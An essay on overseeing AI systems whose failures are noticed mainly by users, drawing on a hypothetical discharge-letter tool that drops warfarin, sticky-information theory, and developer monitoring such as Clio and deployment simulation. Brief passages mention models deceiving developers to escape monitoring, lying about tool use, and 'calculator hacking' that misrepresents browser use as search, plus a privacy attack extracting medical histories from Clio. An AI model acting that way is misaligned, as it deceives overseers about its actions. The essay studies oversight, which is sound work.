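# Who Should Oversee AI Systems When Knowledge of Their Failures Lies with the People Who Use Them

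## Who sees an AI system fail, and who can repair it

Overseeing an AI system means watching how it behaves and judging whether that is acceptable, with the power to have it corrected or stopped. Most laws and standards on AI call for oversight in some form. This is difficult in practice because the people who build a system and the people who work with it learn different things about its faults. Staff on a hospital ward may notice within days that a new tool leaves things out of its letters. The company that built the tool may be the only one able to change it, and may not hear of the problem for months.

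Testing before release does not remove the difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that such tests look for anticipated failures under controlled conditions, and that real use may produce others. Those other failures first become known where people are using the system.

### The parties and what each can see

The developer is the company that trains an AI model or builds the system that others buy. The deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a hospital or a bank, and the user is the person who works with it day to day. An affected person is anyone the system's output affects, even if they never use it. The EU AI Act defines nearly the same roles. *Article 3*, the definitions page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, uses "provider" instead of "developer", and "deployer" for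 an organisation using a system under its authority. It also mentions "affected persons" but doesn't define the phrase. An outside evaluator tests or inspects a system independently of the companies that sell and use it, and a regulator is a public authority with legal powers over those companies.

A developer knows how it trained the model, can examine the model's internals, and can rerun it under test. It may also see inputs and outputs. Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual monitoring: automatic filters screen exchanges as they happen, slower classifiers recheck the flagged ones, and periodic reviews go through the accumulated logs. These methods cover what passes through the system, but not what happens afterwards. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) similarly notes that companies running software agents might not see the agents' downstream effects. Automatic monitoring can also miss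 faults inside the service. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers only reported incidents.

The developer of an AI system is often several companies. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested a tool at an academic hospital in Groningen in the Netherlands. OpenAI had trained the model, Microsoft's cloud service ran it, and Epic, which supplies the hospital's electronic records, had built the tool and written its instructions to the model (the prompt). The hospital could not substitute another model, and Epic keeps the prompt's wording confidential. To protect patients' privacy, the arrangement barred people at outside companies from reviewing inputs and outputs, so neither Epic nor OpenAI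 could read what the tool wrote about a patient.

The deployer knows its own procedures, how it has configured the software, and what its records contain. Users see a single output alongside the case it concerns, so they can catch errors that would look correct to anyone else. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), a study of tools that draft notes from conversations between clinicians and patients, clinicians reported wrong drug names and incomplete instructions for changing a dose. Such feedback shows what users can notice, but it is a poor guide to how often errors occur because busy people do not report every error.

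People affected by an AI system know what happened after someone acted on its output, but they may not connect what happened with the system. After a tool produced inaccurate summaries, an employee of England's National Health Service (NHS) told Fortune (2025) that many elderly or less literate patients might not know anything had gone wrong.

Outside evaluators see as much as their access allows, and regulators see what others report or what they have the power to demand, which can be very little. *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a 2026 report by England's health safety investigator (HSSIB) on ordinary hospital prescribing software, not AI, records that the medicines and devices regulator had received no reports about such software through its own scheme. The scheme accepts reports only on software that counts as a medical device, and many of these systems may not.

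One organisation can fill two of these roles. Chelsea and Westminster, an NHS hospital trust in London, developed the AI discharge-summary tool it has used since August 2025, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026), so the people who can change the tool work for the same employer as those who read its drafts. Other hospitals would not have that advantage under the planned national rollout. Stanford is moving towards an outside supplier. Its hospital switched off its own summary tool in April 2026 ahead of a similar one from the company that supplies its medical records, Stanford University (2026) reported.

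In *Safe beyond sale*, an early work on this question, Stein and Dunlop (2024) distinguished information about which applications a model is built into, how people use them, and what harm follows. They concluded that developers, cloud hosts and application companies each had only part of this information.

### Incidents, near misses and oversight

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not. Definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI incident" only for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential harm. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" also requires harm, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes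 "near harm". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven basic choices in designing a reporting system, including how far a risk must have materialised.

How a failure is defined affects who is in a position to notice it. California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, counts certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The developer is best placed to notice that kind of failure, while hospital staff or the patient at home are best placed to notice a wrong dose in a letter. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) draws a related distinction between security and safety. In conventional computer security, the victim of an attack is usually the system's operator, who has every reason to find out about it. Safety concerns harm to people outside the system, which may not affect the operator.

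Oversight also differs from control, though the two words are often used as synonyms. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" only for operational measures that act before or during use to prevent a failure, such as a hard limit on what a system may do or a requirement that a person approve each output. They use "oversight" for work that either follows a failure or belongs to management and governance. This work includes detecting failures, getting them remedied, and giving people reasons to prevent future ones. Control and oversight overlap in what they call active oversight, where someone watches a system as it runs and intervenes.

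Whether a person oversees a system or is one of its controls depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Their example is an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. The inspector oversees the system from outside if the system is only the production line, but is one of its controls if the system includes the inspector. They accept either description, provided that the people responsible state how the supervision works and what it is for.

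Manheim and Homewood hold that oversight requires the ability to detect failures, which requires understanding the system. They distinguish two reasons why a reviewer misses a mistake. The first is ordinary human error, which a second review helps to catch. The second is that the reviewer lacks the understanding needed to recognise a certain kind of failure, in which case more review of the same sort does not help.

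### A missing drug

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a tool that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue. The tool collects the patient's notes and main medication list from the electronic record, passes them to a language model, and returns a draft for a doctor to check and sign. Most hospitals that use the tool keep every drug on the main list, but this one leaves off warfarin, a drug against blood clots whose dose changes with blood tests. Its pharmacists set up a separate dosing form for warfarin years ago, and the tool does not read that form.

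A 71-year-old woman who takes warfarin because of earlier clots comes in with pneumonia and recovers. The draft letter reads well, describes the pneumonia and the antibiotics correctly, and lists her four other medicines, but it omits the warfarin. The doctor has nine letters to get through and signs it.

On a weekday, the ward pharmacist compares the letter with the dosing form and adds the missing warfarin, so the error is a near miss. On a Saturday, no pharmacist checks the letter, so it goes out uncorrected. The family doctor updates the repeat prescription from it, and the woman stops taking the drug. Three weeks later she is back in hospital with a clot in her lung, which makes the error an incident. She knows she is ill but has no idea that software drafted the letter. If the developer can see the draft at all, it sees a fluent text in which every statement is true.

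In Groningen, the model that drafted patient summaries received laboratory results, imaging findings and details of operations only if someone had also written them into a clinical note. Clinicians there compared 292 AI-drafted summaries with the physicians' own versions and found no significant difference in correctness, but the AI drafts scored lower on completeness. Twenty of the AI drafts scored 2 or lower out of 5 for completeness, and five of those twenty lacked medication details. The raters worked without the full patient record, so they could have missed a drug that both versions left out. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of generative AI in hospital paperwork, cites a pilot in which reviewers found omissions in 18% of 356 AI-drafted notes and invented content in 11.5%.

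Local arrangements matter just as much in older software. HSSIB reports that the same manufacturer's prescribing system guarded against prescribing risks much better in some English hospitals than in others, and that local configuration and upkeep influenced the results more than the manufacturer's design. An earlier investigation examined the case of a 75-year-old woman who took two anticoagulants at once after leaving hospital, which may have caused a bleed. The hospital's discharge summary was not linked to its prescribing system.

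To deal with the warfarin fault properly, somebody has to bring together the following facts.

| Purpose | Fact needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The patient takes warfarin | The patient, the ward staff, the hospital's record |
| Notice | The draft leaves it out | Anyone who reads the draft beside the dosing form; here, the pharmacist |
| Notice | What happened after she went home | The patient, her family, her family doctor |
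| Explain | This hospital keeps warfarin on a separate form | Its pharmacists and records team |
| Explain | Which parts of the record the tool passes to the model | The tool's developer |
| Explain | How the model handles the text it does receive | The tool's developer and the model's developer, through tests |
| Repair | What a change to the form would disrupt on the wards | The hospital |
| Repair | What a change to the tool would disrupt for other customers | The tool's developer |
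| Repair | Which other hospitals keep a drug off the main list | Nobody in full: each hospital knows its own forms, and the developer knows who its customers are |

The pharmacist can see something the developer cannot, that the drug is missing, but cannot tell why. The model may have received the warfarin entry and left it out, or it may never have received it, and the draft would look the same either way. The pharmacist also cannot tell whether forty other hospitals have the same problem. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a failure that recurs across many deployments should count as one incident or many, but someone who sees only one ward would not know that the failure recurs.

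A wrong explanation can lead to a useless repair. A developer told only that "the tool misses drugs" might add an instruction to list every medicine, which changes nothing if the dosing form never reaches the model. Mehri and colleagues took their low-scoring summaries as a sign that the prompt needed refinement. That may well be right for some of the summaries, but a prompt cannot recover information that the tool did not supply. Once both halves of the explanation are known, at least two sound repairs are possible. The developer can make the tool read the form, or the hospital can copy warfarin onto the main list.

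Manheim and Homewood mention a rough measure of supervision, the product of its coverage, detection and remediation rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer screens every draft but, without the patient's record, detects only 2% of omissions and corrects all of those. The product is 1 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. If the hospital's pharmacists check half of the letters, detect 90% of the omissions in them and correct each one, the product is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45. The hospital does far better at correcting letters, but as long as it does not know the cause, the next patient on warfarin will get the same faulty draft.

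There can be a similar gap in responsibility. Several makers of prescribing software told HSSIB that they were responsible for its safety only until a hospital configured it, after which the risk was the hospital's. HSSIB contrasts this with civil aviation, where the manufacturer must approve changes to safety-critical software, including changes to its configuration. For AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system, tell the provider and the authorities if its use may present a risk, and suspend that use. A hospital can do all three without learning why the warfarin went missing.

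Much of what the pharmacist knows is also "sticky", meaning costly to acquire, transfer and use in a new place. Knowledge of an AI system's failures therefore lies largely with the people who use it, while the means of explaining and repairing those failures lie partly elsewhere. The developer could oversee the system, but it would have to spend money and effort bringing users' knowledge to engineers who can act on it. A public body could collect incident reports from many deployers and look for faults that no single hospital could recognise as common. Some would rather place outside evaluators on site at the developer, where they can examine systems and question staff without depending on what the company chooses to write down. Oversight could also fall to the organisation that uses the system, because its staff already know what a correct result looks like there.

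## Sticky information, and what it implies about oversight

The term "sticky information" comes from research on innovation. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (Eric von Hippel, 1994) defines the stickiness of a unit of information as the extra spending needed to move it to a given place in a form that a given seeker can use. Stickiness therefore depends on the seeker as well as the information. A hospital could explain a quirk of its medical records to a neighbouring hospital in one sentence, but an engineer at a software company might first have to learn how a ward orders drugs to understand the same quirk.

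Von Hippel, a management scholar at MIT, wanted to know why the users of a product sometimes improve it themselves instead of asking the manufacturer. Several users had explained in interviews that they expected it to be very hard to tell a manufacturer accurately what they wanted. The resulting theory is about innovation, so applying it to the oversight of AI systems is an inference. Much of the theory carries over to finding the cause of a fault, since that is a form of problem solving. The inference is weaker for judging whether a system is acceptable, which is a different activity.

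### Why information is costly to move

Economists had often treated information as nearly free to pass on. Von Hippel collected several reasons why it often isn't. One is that some knowledge is tacit, meaning people who have it cannot state it. Swimmers stay afloat partly by never emptying their lungs completely, and most don't know they do this. Doctors reach diagnoses by rules they could not write down. A learner can pick up such skills by working beside someone who has them, but this takes a long time.

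Other information is easy to state, but there is too much of it to pass on in full. A scientist who had tried to copy another laboratory's gravitational-wave detector gave the sociologist Harry Collins an example. The copy might fail because of how the original builder glued certain parts, and the builder might not think to mention that a technician always weighed the parts down with a copy of a physics journal, even though saying so would take seconds.

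Stickiness also depends on what the receiver already knows. An artist who wants to make pictures from fractals gains little from a program written for mathematicians, and must either learn some mathematics or find someone to adapt the program. Finally, the holder may choose to make information sticky by charging for it. *Explorations of the Impact of "Sticky" Local Information* (von Hippel, 1998) describes an owner who demands $100,000 for a licence to information that would otherwise cost nothing to send. The information's stickiness is $100,000, the same as if translating and explaining it had cost that much.

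Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured these costs by adding up the resources that companies used to move a manufacturing technology from one country to another. Von Hippel reports that in 26 such projects, transfer accounted for between 2% and 59% of the total project cost, and 19% on average. The figures cover only know-how, such as methods of operation and quality control, and leave out machinery, blueprints and technical specifications. Von Hippel cites Teece's study among those in which both sides cooperated fully, so secrecy does not explain the expense. Local knowledge is not always hard to move, since some of these projects transferred it at very little cost.

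### Why the laboratory could not ask for the right facts

Evidence suggests that a developer cannot avoid most of these costs by asking users a few good questions before release. The most detailed evidence comes from two new machines that a large computer manufacturer built for its own factories. One machine inspected the dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed electronic components on the dots. In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (1995), von Hippel and Tyre examined 27 problems that arose once the machines were in use. Both the designers and the factory staff had been surprised by 22 of them.

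The placing machine used a camera to find metal patterns on each board. It worked well in the laboratory on sample boards from the factory, which were green. One surprise was that it sometimes failed in the factory, and engineers who went to look found that the failures occurred with light yellow boards. The factory staff had always known that colours varied. The designers had not thought to ask about this, and the staff had not mentioned it because they did not know the designers would be interested.

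Colour also became relevant only through the designers' own decisions. It began to matter when they chose to use a camera, and yellow became a problem because the camera and lighting they chose could not pick out metal against it. Someone drawing up a list of questions at the start of the project would have had no more reason to ask about colour than about weight, flexibility or chemical composition.

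Only 5 of the 22 surprises came from facts that existed in the factory but that the designers did not know. In 10 cases the designers already had the relevant fact but did not see its importance. For example, they knew that the factory put solder paste on the boards before placing the components, but they used adhesive tape in their tests because solder would have brought the laboratory under rules on hazardous materials. On real boards, the mounds of paste pushed components sideways. A better flow of information to the laboratory would not have prevented these 10 failures, which is a reason to doubt that reporting a fault to a developer is enough for the developer to understand it.

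In the other 7 cases, the relevant information did not exist until after installation. Some users learned to work with the machines in new ways and then wanted different features. In another case, engineers on a different part of the production process made the plastic coating on the boards slightly thinner. The inspection machine's laser then passed through the coating and reflected off metal inside the board, which made its measurements unreliable. Most of the clashes with existing conditions became apparent within a month of installation, while the problems that arose from users' learning came later. If AI tools follow the same pattern, a single check soon after installation would catch many local faults but miss those that later changes introduce.

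Jensen and Meckling (1992) describe the general difficulty in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*. After a decision has gone wrong, it is often obvious that someone could easily have supplied the critical fact. But nobody knows beforehand which fact will be critical, so people have to pass it on within a much larger body of information, most of which no one will ever use. The effort required to supply the fact is therefore the effort of transferring all of that information.

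Suppose a hospital has 1,000 local facts that might affect an AI tool, and writing up each one for the developer costs $20 in staff time. Sending them all would cost $20,000. If an engineer could instead find the relevant fact in two visits at $1,500 each, the cost would be $3,000. Visits are cheaper whenever there are more than 150 facts to send, since 150 × $20 = $3,000. The circuit-board engineers needed 35 visits to the factories for 27 problems, about 1.3 per problem, so assuming two is not optimistic.

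Sending all the facts can also be cheaper than visiting. If software could export the same thousand facts for $2 each, sending them would cost $2,000 and the visits would be a waste, provided the engineer could recognise the important one. The first investigation also makes later ones cheaper. Once an engineer knows to ask "Do you keep any drug off the main medication list?", asking 39 other hospitals at $20 each costs $780, while visiting them all would cost $117,000.

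### Four ways of dealing with sticky information

The simplest response is to solve the problem where the information is. Von Hippel cites a jet engine whose maintenance costs fell to 30% of their initial level after a decade of use because its users had learned to maintain it better. Breeders of hybrid corn worked separately in each region, since a good variety depended on the local soil, rainfall and pests. In a 2005 study by Lüthje, Herstatt and von Hippel, included in the *Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel*, mountain bikers who invented improvements to their equipment almost always relied on information they already had or had produced themselves.

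*Does sticky information affect the locus of innovation?* (Ogawa, 1997) tests the idea directly, using 24 improvements that the electronics company NEC supplied between 1978 and 1992 to the stock-ordering systems of Seven-Eleven Japan, a chain of convenience stores. Ogawa distinguished between designing what a system should do for the stores and designing the technology to do it. For each improvement, Ogawa used the number of affected store activities that were new to NEC as a proxy for the stickiness of the chain's information about its needs, and the number of component technologies that were new to the chain as a proxy for the stickiness of NEC's technical information.

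Von Hippel reports the results as Kendall correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two rankings agree. The stickier the information about needs, the more of the related work the chain did itself (0.58). The stickier the technical information, the less of the technical work the chain did (−0.48). A rival theory holds that whoever expects the most profit does the innovating. Ogawa did not expect profit to explain the pattern, because an agreement kept NEC from selling any of these improvements to other chains for two years, however the two companies divided the work. This is good evidence for the sticky-information theory, though it comes from one pair of companies and measures novelty instead of actual transfer costs. The correlations also don't show whether the results were better when the work was done near the information.

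When two places each hold sticky information, people may go back and forth between them, which von Hippel calls iteration. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, studied this in the same 27 circuit-board problems. Engineers moved between laboratory and factory 61 times, an average of 2.3 times per problem, with a range of zero to seven. The trip took two to three hours by car, but they could grasp the nature of only 2 of the 27 problems without some direct visual inspection.

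In one case, users complained that the machine's placements were drifting out of position. The engineer, working by telephone, concluded that they must be programming it wrongly, which they denied. When the engineer finally visited, the engineer immediately noticed two loose screws on the camera head. Users could have checked the screws at any time if someone had asked. "The problem is not whether the data exists, but what constitutes data," the engineer said. The users watched for badly placed parts and had no firm idea how the machine itself should look, whereas the engineer expected tight screws and was surprised to see loose ones.

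Only 13% of the moves led to substantial joint discussion with users or colleagues. In the other 87%, the engineers had mainly gone to observe, run tests or use equipment, so bringing the right people together in a meeting would not have been enough. An engineer investigating an AI tool may be able to do some of the observing and testing remotely, because software can run in more than one place. The engineer would still need access to the deployer's system and records, which in a hospital include patients' data.

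Going back and forth saves money only if the interim results are easier to transfer than the knowledge behind them. A Danish bakery developing a cake for a British retailer sent five rounds of samples in three months. The retailer did not need to know how to bake, and the bakery did not need to understand a kind of British social gathering unknown in Denmark. For an AI system, the equivalent of a cake sample might be a failing example that a hospital can send and a developer can rerun.

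If going back and forth is too expensive, the parties can divide the problem so that each part draws on information held in one place. Von Hippel calls this task partitioning. Some divisions require much less consultation than others. One company can design an aircraft's body while another designs its engine, but two companies designing the front and back halves would have to consult each other constantly. Makers of custom computer chips found a better way to divide the work. A customer used to describe the chip it wanted, the manufacturer designed and built an expensive prototype, and the customer's tests usually exposed mistakes that sent both back to the beginning. Manufacturers later put the limits of their production process into design software, so customers could design and simulate the application-specific part of the chip themselves without learning how the factory worked.

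That design software is also an example of the remaining response, which von Hippel calls "unsticking" information. This means spending money once to make the information cheaper to transfer afterwards. Airlines and hotels did the same when they put schedules and reservations into databases that customers could search.

Each response has a counterpart in the oversight of AI.

| Response to sticky information | Possible arrangement for AI oversight | Condition for keeping costs low |
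|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem where the information is | The deployer's staff check the system's work and can suspend its use | They can recognise and deal with the fault without the developer's knowledge |
| Go back and forth | Investigators observe the system at the deployer, run tests at the developer, and return | Test results and failing examples are easier to move than the knowledge behind them |
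| Divide the problem | The developer supplies testing tools and describes the system's limits, and each deployer tests its own cases | Neither side often has to consult the other |
| Unstick the information | Deployers send standard reports, or the system sends records of use automatically (telemetry), to a developer or public body | Many people need the same information, and someone knows which details to record |

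Dividing the work may be harder for AI than it was for chips. A chip manufacturer knew the limits of its production process well enough to write them into a program, while an AI developer often cannot predict where a model will fail. The table also shows that outside evaluators placed at the developer would have access to the developer's information but no better access to a hospital ward than its own staff have, so they would still need to visit deployers or receive reports from them.

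### Who has a reason to pay

Von Hippel argues that the incentive to pay for unsticking information grows with the number of times someone will need it. If unsticking a piece of information costs *C* and saves *s* each of the *n* times it moves, the investment pays when *n* × *s* is greater than *C*. A chip manufacturer's customers all needed the same facts about its production process, but each customer's application was different. The incentive to unstick the manufacturer's information was therefore *n* times as large as any one customer's incentive to unstick its own. Manufacturers invested in the software, and customers took over the work of designing the custom part.

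The same reasoning favours sending a developer's tools to the organisations that use its AI system. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a testing kit costs $50,000 to build and saves each hospital $2,000 in working out how to test the system. The savings cover the cost once 25 hospitals use the kit. But if a hospital's local information would save the developer $2,000 only once, the hospital could justify spending at most $2,000 to make it transferable.

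This conclusion assumes that each user's information is useful only once, which is false when the same fault occurs at many sites. If 40 hospitals have the same fault, a clear description of how to recognise it is useful 40 times, and the incentive argument supports unsticking the users' information and collecting it centrally. So whether the theory favours local testing or central reporting depends largely on what proportion of faults are shared between sites.

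The chip manufacturer paid for its software and recovered the cost through its own customers, but when a hospital pays to report a shared fault, other hospitals receive most of the benefit. If the report costs $200 in staff time and saves each of 39 other hospitals $500, they save $19,500 in total, while the hospital that wrote it may gain nothing. The developer has some reason to pay for the report, because it serves all 40 hospitals and could make one repair for all of them. Where the developer's interest is weak, a public body could fund or require the reporting.

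Nobody knows at the start whether a fault is local or shared. A reasonable response would be to collect brief, cheap reports of many faults and pay for a full investigation when several look alike. This would work less well for a shared fault whose symptoms differ between sites, such as one that looks like a missing drug in one hospital and a wrong dose in another.

### From where people solve problems to who should oversee

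Von Hippel claims that, other things being equal, problem solving tends to take place where sticky information is. Concluding that oversight should take place there requires further argument. Von Hippel also does not treat work by users as the best choice everywhere. *User Learning, "Sticky Information," and User-Based Design* (1995) describes the traditional method, in which manufacturers gather information about users' needs and design the product themselves, as very successful under many conditions. The method works less well when needs change quickly or the information is sticky.

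In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an attack on the central planning of economies, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that decisions should go to the people with local knowledge. He thought much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a central authority, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in ways that matter for the decision. A national count of "omissions" in AI-drafted letters would have this defect if it combined drugs that a model left out with drugs that were missing from its input.

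Hayek also cautioned that the "man on the spot" cannot decide well from local knowledge alone, because he needs to know how his decision fits into the wider economy. In a market, prices supply much of that information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use it can respond by using less without knowing what caused the shortage. A hospital has no similar way to learn that forty others have the same fault in their AI systems. Hayek's argument therefore supports local oversight of AI only if someone also provides a way for users to learn about failures elsewhere.

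Local decision makers may also have the wrong aims. Jensen and Meckling observe that Hayek assumed people with the relevant knowledge would use their authority properly, but never explained how this would come about. An organisation can either pass knowledge to the people with authority or give authority to the people with knowledge. As a chief executive passes a decision further down the hierarchy, the cost of poor information falls until the decision reaches the people with the relevant knowledge. The cost of conflicting aims rises, because those people have their own interests. The decision is best made where the sum of the two costs is lowest, which need not be where the knowledge is greatest.

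Suppose a hospital oversees its own AI tool and loses $20,000 a year to faults it doesn't understand and $60,000 to faults it tolerates because it is short of staff. If an outside body oversaw the tool instead, the hospital might lose $50,000 a year because that body didn't know the wards well and $10,000 because it had conflicting aims. On these invented figures, the outside body would be the better overseer even though it knew less, since the total loss would be $60,000 rather than $80,000.

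Jensen and Meckling's model needs some adjustment to fit AI. They measure the cost of conflicting aims relative to the aims of a chief executive, so that cost is zero when the executive decides. Oversight of an AI system is meant to protect the people it affects, and nobody in the chain shares their interests exactly. A developer wants to keep selling the system. A hospital may want to keep saving time with it or avoid admitting mistakes. Moving oversight between them therefore changes the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

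Jensen and Meckling also distinguish carrying out a decision from approving and monitoring it, and they accept that monitoring too should move closer to the work when the people there have the knowledge it requires. A hospital could follow this advice by having pharmacists monitor a tool that another department chose and runs. The pharmacists would be only partly independent, because they would still work for the same hospital.

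Von Hippel's *Economics of Product Development by Users* (1998) treats conflicting aims as a reason to give work to users. A supplier has an incentive to make something good enough for many customers, while each user wants one that is exactly right for them. But specialists improve with practice, which is a reason not to give the work to users. Von Hippel expects suppliers to hand custom design over to users when four conditions hold: users' needs differ, conflicting aims make it costly to rely on the supplier, the users' information is sticky, and the supplier's relevant information is not. Hospitals plausibly meet the first three conditions. The fourth is doubtful where the developer keeps its prompt confidential or cannot explain the model's behaviour.

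The argument about aims also assumes that the user is the person who benefits from a good solution, as was true of the mountain bikers. In a hospital, the doctor uses the tool but the patient suffers if it fails, so the doctor has a weaker incentive than a mountain biker to get the tool exactly right.

Even in the circuit-board factories, where staff noticed all 22 surprises first, the engineers remained responsible for diagnosing and fixing them. They could do so easily because the laboratories and factories belonged to the same company. An AI developer and a hospital are separate organisations, and each may need the other's permission to investigate. If oversight includes the power to have a system corrected, a deployer that cannot change the model needs leverage over the developer, such as a contract, a regulator's support or a realistic option to stop using the product.

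The machines' failures were also obvious, because the machines stopped or misplaced parts. A fluent letter that omits a drug gives no such sign, so nobody may know about the error yet. Von Hippel's theory doesn't cover this case, because it deals with the cost of moving information that somebody already has. Whoever oversees the system, someone has to be given the time and the duty to look for such errors.

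Stickiness is deliberately defined without regard to why information is hard to move. This helps in predicting where work will happen, but a lawmaker has to know the reason. A law can require a company to disclose a confidential prompt to its customers, or allow approved investigators to read records that privacy rules now keep from them, but it cannot make a pharmacist's tacit skill easy to write down. A legal duty to report known problems would not have revealed the fact about the yellow boards either, because the factory staff had no problem to report until the camera failed.

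## The case for bringing the knowledge to the developer

A pharmacist can correct a letter that omits warfarin but cannot change the model that drafted it. Most customers of the leading AI companies use the models over the internet, and the developer keeps the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. If the fault lies in the model, only the developer can fix it, so any other overseer would have to persuade the developer to act. One fix by the developer also reaches every customer.

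The developer can also compare how the same model behaves in hundreds of organisations, and it gets much of this information without asking. The circuit-board engineers had to drive two or three hours to look at a machine, but when a model runs on the developer's own servers, every prompt and response passes through them. The developer can therefore "unstick" this information with little effort.

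### Faults too rare for one hospital to recognise

Suppose a tool that drafts discharge summaries has a fault that appears once in 50,000 uses. A hospital using it 10,000 times a year will see the fault about once in five years. Across 200 such hospitals, the fault will appear about 40 times a year. If the cases fall at random, about 36 of the hospitals will have at least one case in a given year, and only three or four will have more than one. Staff at a hospital with only one case cannot tell whether it is a recurring fault or a one-off mistake.

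All 40 cases pass through the developer's servers, but the developer still has to recognise them. At the detection rates invented for the warfarin example, a developer that screens every draft and detects 2% of omissions would find 0.8 cases a year. If pharmacists check half of the letters and detect 90% of the omissions in them, the hospitals together would find 18 cases a year, but each hospital would find only one about every eleven years. The developer would find more than any single hospital but far fewer than all of them together, and it would have to detect more than 45% of omissions to overtake them without their help. The argument from rare failures therefore depends on how well a developer can find faults in its own records.

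### Logs, corrections and interviews

Logs are the most basic telemetry. By default, OpenAI keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days on customers who build products on its models, so that it can enforce its usage policies. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as permitted and prohibited. A letter that omits warfarin doesn't violate the usage policies, so finding it would require a different classifier and something to compare the letter with.

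Users could supply that comparison through their ordinary work. If the tool sent back each change that staff made to a draft, the developer would see that people at one hospital kept adding the same drug. An engineer would still have to find out why, but would know which hospital to ask. The pharmacist would not have to write a report, since correcting the letter is already part of the job. But this method would miss failures like the Saturday letter, which nobody corrected and which would therefore look in the developer's data like a draft that was right the first time.

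Developers also ask users directly. Anthropic has used an AI system to interview 81,000 users of its Claude models. But it runs these interviews only on its plans for individuals, not on its commercial products, which a hospital would be more likely to use.

### Summaries of conversations that nobody reads

Users send AI services millions of messages a day, many of them private, so a developer cannot simply have its staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described Anthropic's first system for learning from conversations without reading them. It works in five steps:

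1. A model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups the similar ones.
3. Another model writes a title and short summary for each group.
4. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad topics to narrow ones.
5. Analysts explore the results on a map, where they can look for groups they did not expect.

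To protect privacy, Clio normally discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any summary that still reveals private information.

On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. If a discharge letter cost as much to process as a conversation, processing all 2 million letters from the 200 hospitals would cost about $980 a year, less than the $1,500 assumed earlier for one visit by an engineer.

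Clio also found patterns that were not visible in any single conversation. For example, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable on its own, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam. Anthropic used Clio to check its safety classifiers as well, and found that they wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

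These successes mostly concern what people ask for, and the 94% measures how well Clio sorts topics. Judging whether an answer was good is harder. A complete discharge letter and one that omits warfarin belong to the same topic, so Clio would group them together unless an analyst thought to ask about missing drugs and the model could detect them from the text.

Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour. The minimum group size adds to the problem, because the hypothetical fault produces only 40 cases a year and *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of such a minimum. Anthropic drops the minimum when it uses Clio for safety investigations, and a few authorised staff can then trace results to individual accounts. Looking for rare faults this way gives up some of the privacy that made the method acceptable.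 Even the full set of protections can fail. Annamalai and colleagues planted conversations in a local copy of Clio and used them to extract the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient chats they targeted.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in spring 2026 it let three outside research groups use it to study Claude conversations. Anthropic found that a poorly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Its own staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations. The engineer who found the loose screws on the placing machine wasn't looking for them, and someone who sees only categories and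 percentages is less likely to make that kind of discovery.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Logs and summaries show failures that have already reached users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting failures before a model is released. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The model being considered for release then writes its own reply. Automated checks search these replies for new kinds of failure and count the known kinds. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast of its rate after release. OpenAI can later check the forecast by running the same checks on real conversations with the released model.

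OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a fault that would occur 40 times a year across the 200 hospitals, a typical forecast would be 60 or about 27. Forecasts this accurate can help a developer decide whether to delay a release.

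The worst errors were much larger. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports one for "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser while presenting the action as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With an error like that, a hospital group expecting 40 cases would get 840. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real service. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

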